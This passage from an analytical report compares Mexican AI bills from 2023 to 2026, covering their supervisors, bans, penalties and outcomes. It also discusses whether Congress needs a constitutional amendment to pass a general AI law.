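The rule and the committee's list make it very likely that the bill is dead, but its status in the Interior Ministry's legislative database remains unconfirmed. A deputy who wanted to revive the text would be safest introducing it as a new bill.

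### The scholars' verdict

The most detailed expert assessment, an article by Mendoza Becerril and Silva López, came out after the bill had lapsed. The journal *Alegatos* published it on 3 March 2025, in an issue dated September–December 2024. The delay matters little because they wanted to identify ethical standards that other bills should consider, whether or not this one passed.

Mendoza Becerril and Silva López call the bill a significant advance. They praise it for putting people at the centre, as UNESCO's Recommendation does, and for emphasising human rights, non-discrimination, transparency and responsibility. However, they describe provisions that are absent from the May 2023 text. Their praise on human rights and non-discrimination still holds, since both are in Articles 1 and 17, but their praise on transparency and responsibility mostly does not, because it depends on the missing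 provisions. They also credit the bill with encouraging responsible innovation, but the only support for this in the text is a general statement that the Council should contribute to technological development.

Their main criticism is that the bill sets out general principles without showing how to apply them in particular sectors or situations. This is true of the May text. They are also right that the bill lacks clear mechanisms for supervision and compliance.

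The May text sets out a structure for the Council but does not cover its funding and gives it few powers, so the criticism that the Council is underspecified is only partly right.

They find no clear mechanism for civil society to participate and fear that this would weaken the law's legitimacy. This criticism only partly applies to the May text, which reserves two Council seats for civil society. These groups would still have been a minority on the Council, with no defined role outside it.

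Finally, they object that the bill ignores autonomous AI and malicious use. They are right about autonomous AI, but Article 18 bans some malicious uses. In their conclusion they prefer a later proposal for Mexico City's public bodies, which they think does better on transparency, explainability, cooperation and dialogue.

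## How later Mexican bills answered the same questions

In the three years after Loyola Vera presented his bill, other Mexican legislators proposed laws with specific prohibitions, fines and regulators that could inspect companies. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI law.

### Two alternatives from 2023

A 2023 bill by Jaime Bueno Zertuche, a deputy of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), would have created an autonomous agency to develop and run national AI policy, with public and private participation. The agency would have addressed the complaint that Mexico had let its 2018 strategy lapse better than an ethics council would, because it would have been responsible for writing a new strategy. It would have done less for people whom an AI system had treated unfairly. The bill did not become law.

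Gustavo Madero Muñoz, a senator and former national president of PAN, preferred prohibitions and fines. His *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, dated 27 November 2023, defines AI as computer systems that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition works better in a statute than Loyola Vera's, which calls AI a "scientific discipline". Madero Muñoz's bill also has separate terms for developers, AI service providers and users.

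Article 4 contains five bans:

- selling systems that use subliminal techniques likely to harm users;
- exploiting people's age or disability to alter their behaviour substantially;
- developing and selling services that discriminate against a group;
- identifying people remotely by biometrics, in real time, in public places, with exceptions for finding victims and offenders and for national security;
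- altering images, audio or data in order to present them as true.

The first two closely follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but Madero Muñoz dropped the Commission's requirement of likely physical or psychological harm from the second. Under his version, an AI system that persuades teenagers to buy more trainers could therefore break the law.

The ban on discrimination does not require a discriminatory purpose, so it could cover unintended bias, which Loyola Vera's Article 18 arguably could not. It might still not cover the bank in the earlier example, because the ban applies to "development *and* commercialisation", and the bank developed its credit model but does not offer it to anyone as an AI service.

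The supervisor would have been the National Copyright Institute. Using an existing body would have avoided the cost of a new one, but copyright officials are an odd choice to judge facial recognition or credit scoring. The institute could have acted only on a complaint from someone with an interest in the case. The accused company would have had five working days to reply and might have received five more to produce evidence. The institute would then have had at most five to decide, which is very little time to examine a complex model.

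The bill set fines of 100 to 2,000 "units of measurement and updating", the index that Mexican law uses for penalties. At the 2023 value of 103.74 pesos per unit, the maximum was about 207,000 pesos, or roughly US$12,000. That would matter to a small firm, but a large bank could treat it as a minor cost. The bill did not become law either.

Madero Muñoz does not cite Loyola Vera, but both quote the same 2020 article by Cedillo. According to his bibliography, Madero Muñoz consulted it on 25 May 2023, the day after Loyola Vera presented his bill. The timing suggests a possible link, but the article was public and the bills have almost no provisions in common. Madero Muñoz also covers fake photographs and AI-generated content, which Loyola Vera's memorandum leaves out.

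### Rules that depend on risk

In early 2024, Ricardo Monreal, then Morena's leader in the Senate, proposed a federal law that followed the European approach. It classifies AI systems as unacceptable, high or low risk, and bans the unacceptable ones. It also covers foreign providers that offer their systems in Mexico, which Loyola Vera's bill would probably not have covered.

Monreal's bill would have given supervision to the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), advised by a new national AI commission, but Congress did not pass it. The IFT had technical staff and experience regulating large companies. Mexico has since abolished it, so anyone reviving the bill would have to choose another supervisor.

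Óscar Bautista Villegas, a deputy of the Green Party (PVEM), proposed a much more detailed system on 17 September 2025. His *Ley General para el Desarrollo Ético y Tecnológico de la Inteligencia Artificial* has forty-one articles and sorts AI systems by a traffic-light scheme. Red covers systems that affect fundamental rights, public safety or critical infrastructure, including those that assess students and workers or control access to essential services. Yellow covers virtual assistants and recommendation systems, and green covers entertainment and administrative tools.

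A red system would need audits, tests in a controlled environment and a certificate from the regulator before use. Systems in the lower categories would still have many obligations. Article 10 requires anyone who designs, develops or uses AI to register their systems, carry out impact assessments and document training data. Other articles add independent audits and an assessment of energy use and carbon emissions. The bakery with a chatbot, which would have had to inform the Council under Loyola Vera's bill, would have had far more paperwork under this one.

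Article 15 bans four uses of AI:

- subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm;
- discriminatory social scoring;
- biometric identification in public places without legal justification, except to prevent imminent threats or find victims of crime;
- malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that attack human rights or public security.

Unlike Loyola Vera's bill, Bautista Villegas's would turn some of UNESCO's objections to social scoring and surveillance into law. Its deepfake ban is also narrower than the one in Madero Muñoz's bill.

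The rejected loan applicant would be much better off under this bill. Credit is plausibly an essential service, in which case the bank would need a certificate before using its model. The applicant could find out that a model was involved, ask for a human review and complain to the regulator. If the regulator turned her down, she could appeal to an independent body. The regulator could also examine the training data, and she could claim compensation for any harm.

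A specialised unit within the federal government's Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency would enforce the law. The unit would have technical and operational autonomy and could audit and punish companies. The explanatory memorandum, however, describes a regulator with a different name in the anti-corruption ministry. The articles would prevail, but the mismatch suggests that Bautista Villegas changed the design late and did not update the memorandum.

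Penalties range from a written warning to the withdrawal of authorisation, with suspensions of up to twelve months and fines of up to 15% of "annual income or profits generated by the infraction". Those two measures can produce very different fines. If a company earns one billion pesos a year and gained ten million from a breach, the maximum fine would be 150 million pesos based on annual income, but 1.5 million based on profits from the breach. The smaller fine would leave the company 8.5 million pesos ahead. The bill sets three levels of fine but does not specify which breaches belong to which, so a company could challenge its fine in court.

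Some of the duties are also unrealistic. Article 28 requires AI systems to avoid hallucinations, meaning false but plausible answers, and no chatbot developer can promise that. The law would take effect the day after publication, but the regulator and its certification rules would not be due for 180 days, so a hospital could need a certificate before anyone could issue one.

### The Senate's draft of April 2026

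The Senate's special commission on AI, chaired by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI, published a working document for a general AI law in July 2025. According to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026), the document uses four levels of risk. The law would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, impose stricter controls on high-risk systems, set transparency duties for limited-risk systems, and leave minimal-risk systems under ordinary law.

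A fuller version followed in April 2026. El Cronista describes a proposal that grades offences as minor, serious or very serious. The grade determines the punishment once someone has broken a rule. A law can also grade systems by risk, which determines what a hospital, for example, must do before it switches on a diagnostic program.

The very serious offences include manipulating people's thinking, politics or elections for anti-democratic ends, operating autonomous systems capable of causing grave harm, and developing tools mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation. Sanctions rise from a public reprimand through fines and suspensions to the permanent closure of a platform.

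The proposal also bans practices that seriously harm women or girls, whether intentionally or as a foreseeable result of a system's design. Foreseeability is a useful compromise between Loyola Vera's test of purpose and strict liability, under which a company is liable even for harm it could not have expected. According to El Cronista, though, this test covers only harm to women and girls, so it would not help an Indigenous man rejected by a biased credit model.

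A new National Authority on AI would certify systems, impose sanctions and publish annual reports on emerging risks. Its advisory council would draw members from government, business, universities and civil society, much as Loyola Vera's Council would have, but it would only advise, leaving enforcement to the authority. An observatory of algorithmic equality would look for bias against women and vulnerable groups. The proposal also includes tax incentives, a national AI fund and "neurorights", which protect mental privacy and freedom of thought from AI and devices that interact with the brain.

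El Economista reported in July 2026 that the commission's draft had still not become a formal bill. The commission had announced on 21 April that it was ready to present one, and said on 30 April that it was preparing a legal framework and a national plan, but the session ended without the draft reaching the full Senate. At least four earlier bills had also proposed AI laws, so El Cronista is not quite right to report that the Senate "presented" this proposal or to call it the first of its kind in Mexico.

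Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, a Morena senator, filed a bill, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026), on 11 February. El Economista reports that it would cover the public and private sectors and create a national agency to classify systems and set criteria for assessing their impact. Fines would be proportional to the effects of a breach and the benefit gained from it, which avoids some of the problems with Bautista Villegas's percentages. The Senate sent the bill to committees and had not approved it by July.

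### What recurred and what changed

The proposals with the most detailed rules for developers and users compare as follows.

| Proposal | Supervisor | What it bans | Penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyola Vera, May 2023 | New ethics council | Misuse for manipulation, discrimination or violating the rule of law | None of its own | Very likely lapsed in August 2024 |
| Madero Muñoz, November 2023 | Copyright institute | Five named uses | Fines of 100–2,000 units | Not passed |
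| Monreal, early 2024 | Telecommunications institute | Systems of unacceptable risk | Fines | Not passed |
| Bautista Villegas, September 2025 | New unit in the federal digital agency | Four named uses | Fines of up to 15%, suspension, loss of authorisation | Not passed |
| Senate draft, April 2026 | New national authority | Practices graded by seriousness | Reprimand to permanent closure | Not a formal bill by July 2026 |

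Ethical principles remained common, and some bills kept "ethical" in their titles. In April 2025, Gabriela Jiménez of Morena proposed a law for the "ethical, sovereign and inclusive" development of AI, which the Chamber published in its *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2025). Most of the proposals also included a new public body. Loyola Vera's Council would have watched and reported, while the bodies in the later proposals could certify systems or punish companies. Robotics mostly disappeared as a separate subject.

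The later bills seem to borrow more from Europe than from Loyola Vera. Bautista Villegas relies on the same constitutional articles as Loyola Vera but does not cite him, makes the argument in his own words, and adds a court precedent. Most of the later bans are also closer to those in the European proposal than to Loyola Vera's one prohibition.

### Whether the Constitution has to name AI

Legislators also disagreed about whether Congress could pass an AI law without first amending the Constitution. Loyola Vera thought it could, because section XVII of Article 73 already covers information technologies. Bautista Villegas agreed, citing a precedent in which, by his summary, the Supreme Court read section XVII broadly enough to include emerging technologies, so that Congress need not keep amending the Constitution as technology changes. Madero Muñoz reached a similar conclusion on different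 grounds, including Congress's general power to pass the laws it needs to carry out its other powers.

Other legislators wanted the constitution to give Congress an express power to legislate on AI. In July 2025 Iraís Reyes of Citizens' Movement proposed adding AI to Article 73, which lists Congress's powers (*Gaceta Parlamentaria*, 2025). On 6 August Eruviel Ávila Villegas, the PVEM deputy who chairs the Chamber's science committee, proposed a wider amendment on AI and emerging technologies, which deputies from several parties signed (*Gaceta Parlamentaria*, 2025). Six weeks later Bautista Villegas, also of the PVEM, filed a bill that assumed no amendment was necessary.

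Some legislators who propose an express power may think Congress already has it and only want to prevent lawsuits over the point. The Senate commission's working document takes a firmer position. According to El Economista's account of it, Congress would have to amend Articles 3 and 73 before passing the general law, and then bring seventeen other legal instruments into line with that law.

The type of law explains much of this disagreement. A *federal* law operates within the federal government's own powers, while a *general* law also divides responsibilities among the federation, the states and the municipalities. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that Congress can pass a general law only when a clause in the Constitution calls for it. Garduño reported in *From Data to Principles* (2025) that Zapata wants a general law. A constitutional amendment is the safer way to get one.

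Loyola Vera's bill gave no tasks to states or municipalities, so section XVII was probably enough authority for most of it. Bautista Villegas's bill is harder to justify because he calls it a general law and mentions coordination with states and municipalities, but section XVII does not require Congress to divide powers over AI. His best defence would be that the regulator, the register and the fines are all federal, despite the title.

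A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber and the approval of a majority of state legislatures. The governing coalition has won such votes since 2024, notably for its judicial reform, so passage is possible. But the amendment adds a step before the Senate commission's law can start.

### Mexican AI law in December 2026

Mexico still has no general AI law, but some narrower rules apply to companies. El Economista reported in July that federal reforms cover the cloning of artists' voices and images and the algorithms that digital platforms use to manage workers. Mexican firms that offer AI services in Europe must also follow European rules. Other large areas, such as credit scoring, fall under older laws on discrimination and personal data.

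The nearest equivalent to Loyola Vera's ethical principles is the Chapultepec Principles of January 2026. They are not binding, so a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty for doing so. (The Chamber's gazette of 12 April 2025 also contains an AI "dictamen", but it is training material for a youth seminar, not a committee report.)

The states have moved faster than Congress. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) counted about 200 state proposals by August, and local congresses had approved 39 of them. Only two states had defined AI, so a company working across the country could face several sets of rules without knowing whether its software counts as AI in each state. This is the best practical argument for a general law, since a purely federal law would not by itself coordinate what the states do.

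Work on new bills continued in the autumn. The Mexican Academy of Communication made 58 proposals on a Senate AI bill, according to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). It also joined discussions of another bill deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez are preparing.

In September, President Claudia Sheinbaum called for a public debate on AI and opposed banning it. She went further on 3 December, calling regulation "indispensable" and announcing discussion forums for specialists and legislators in 2027, as Gutierrez reported in *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). The forums will cover subjects including education, business, public services and data centres. Castillo Vázquez quotes her in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (2026) as saying that Mexico must avoid mistakes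 in regulating AI without leaving its people vulnerable. She had also asked the visiting head of OpenAI for the company's view on regulation.

Her support matters because the previous legislature's science committee acted quickly on a president's bill while Loyola Vera's waited. But she has announced only a discussion and has not yet announced a text. Any deputy's AI bill that still has no committee report when the LXVI Legislature ends on 31 August 2027 will lapse, unless the Chamber changes the rule that probably ended Loyola Vera's bill.
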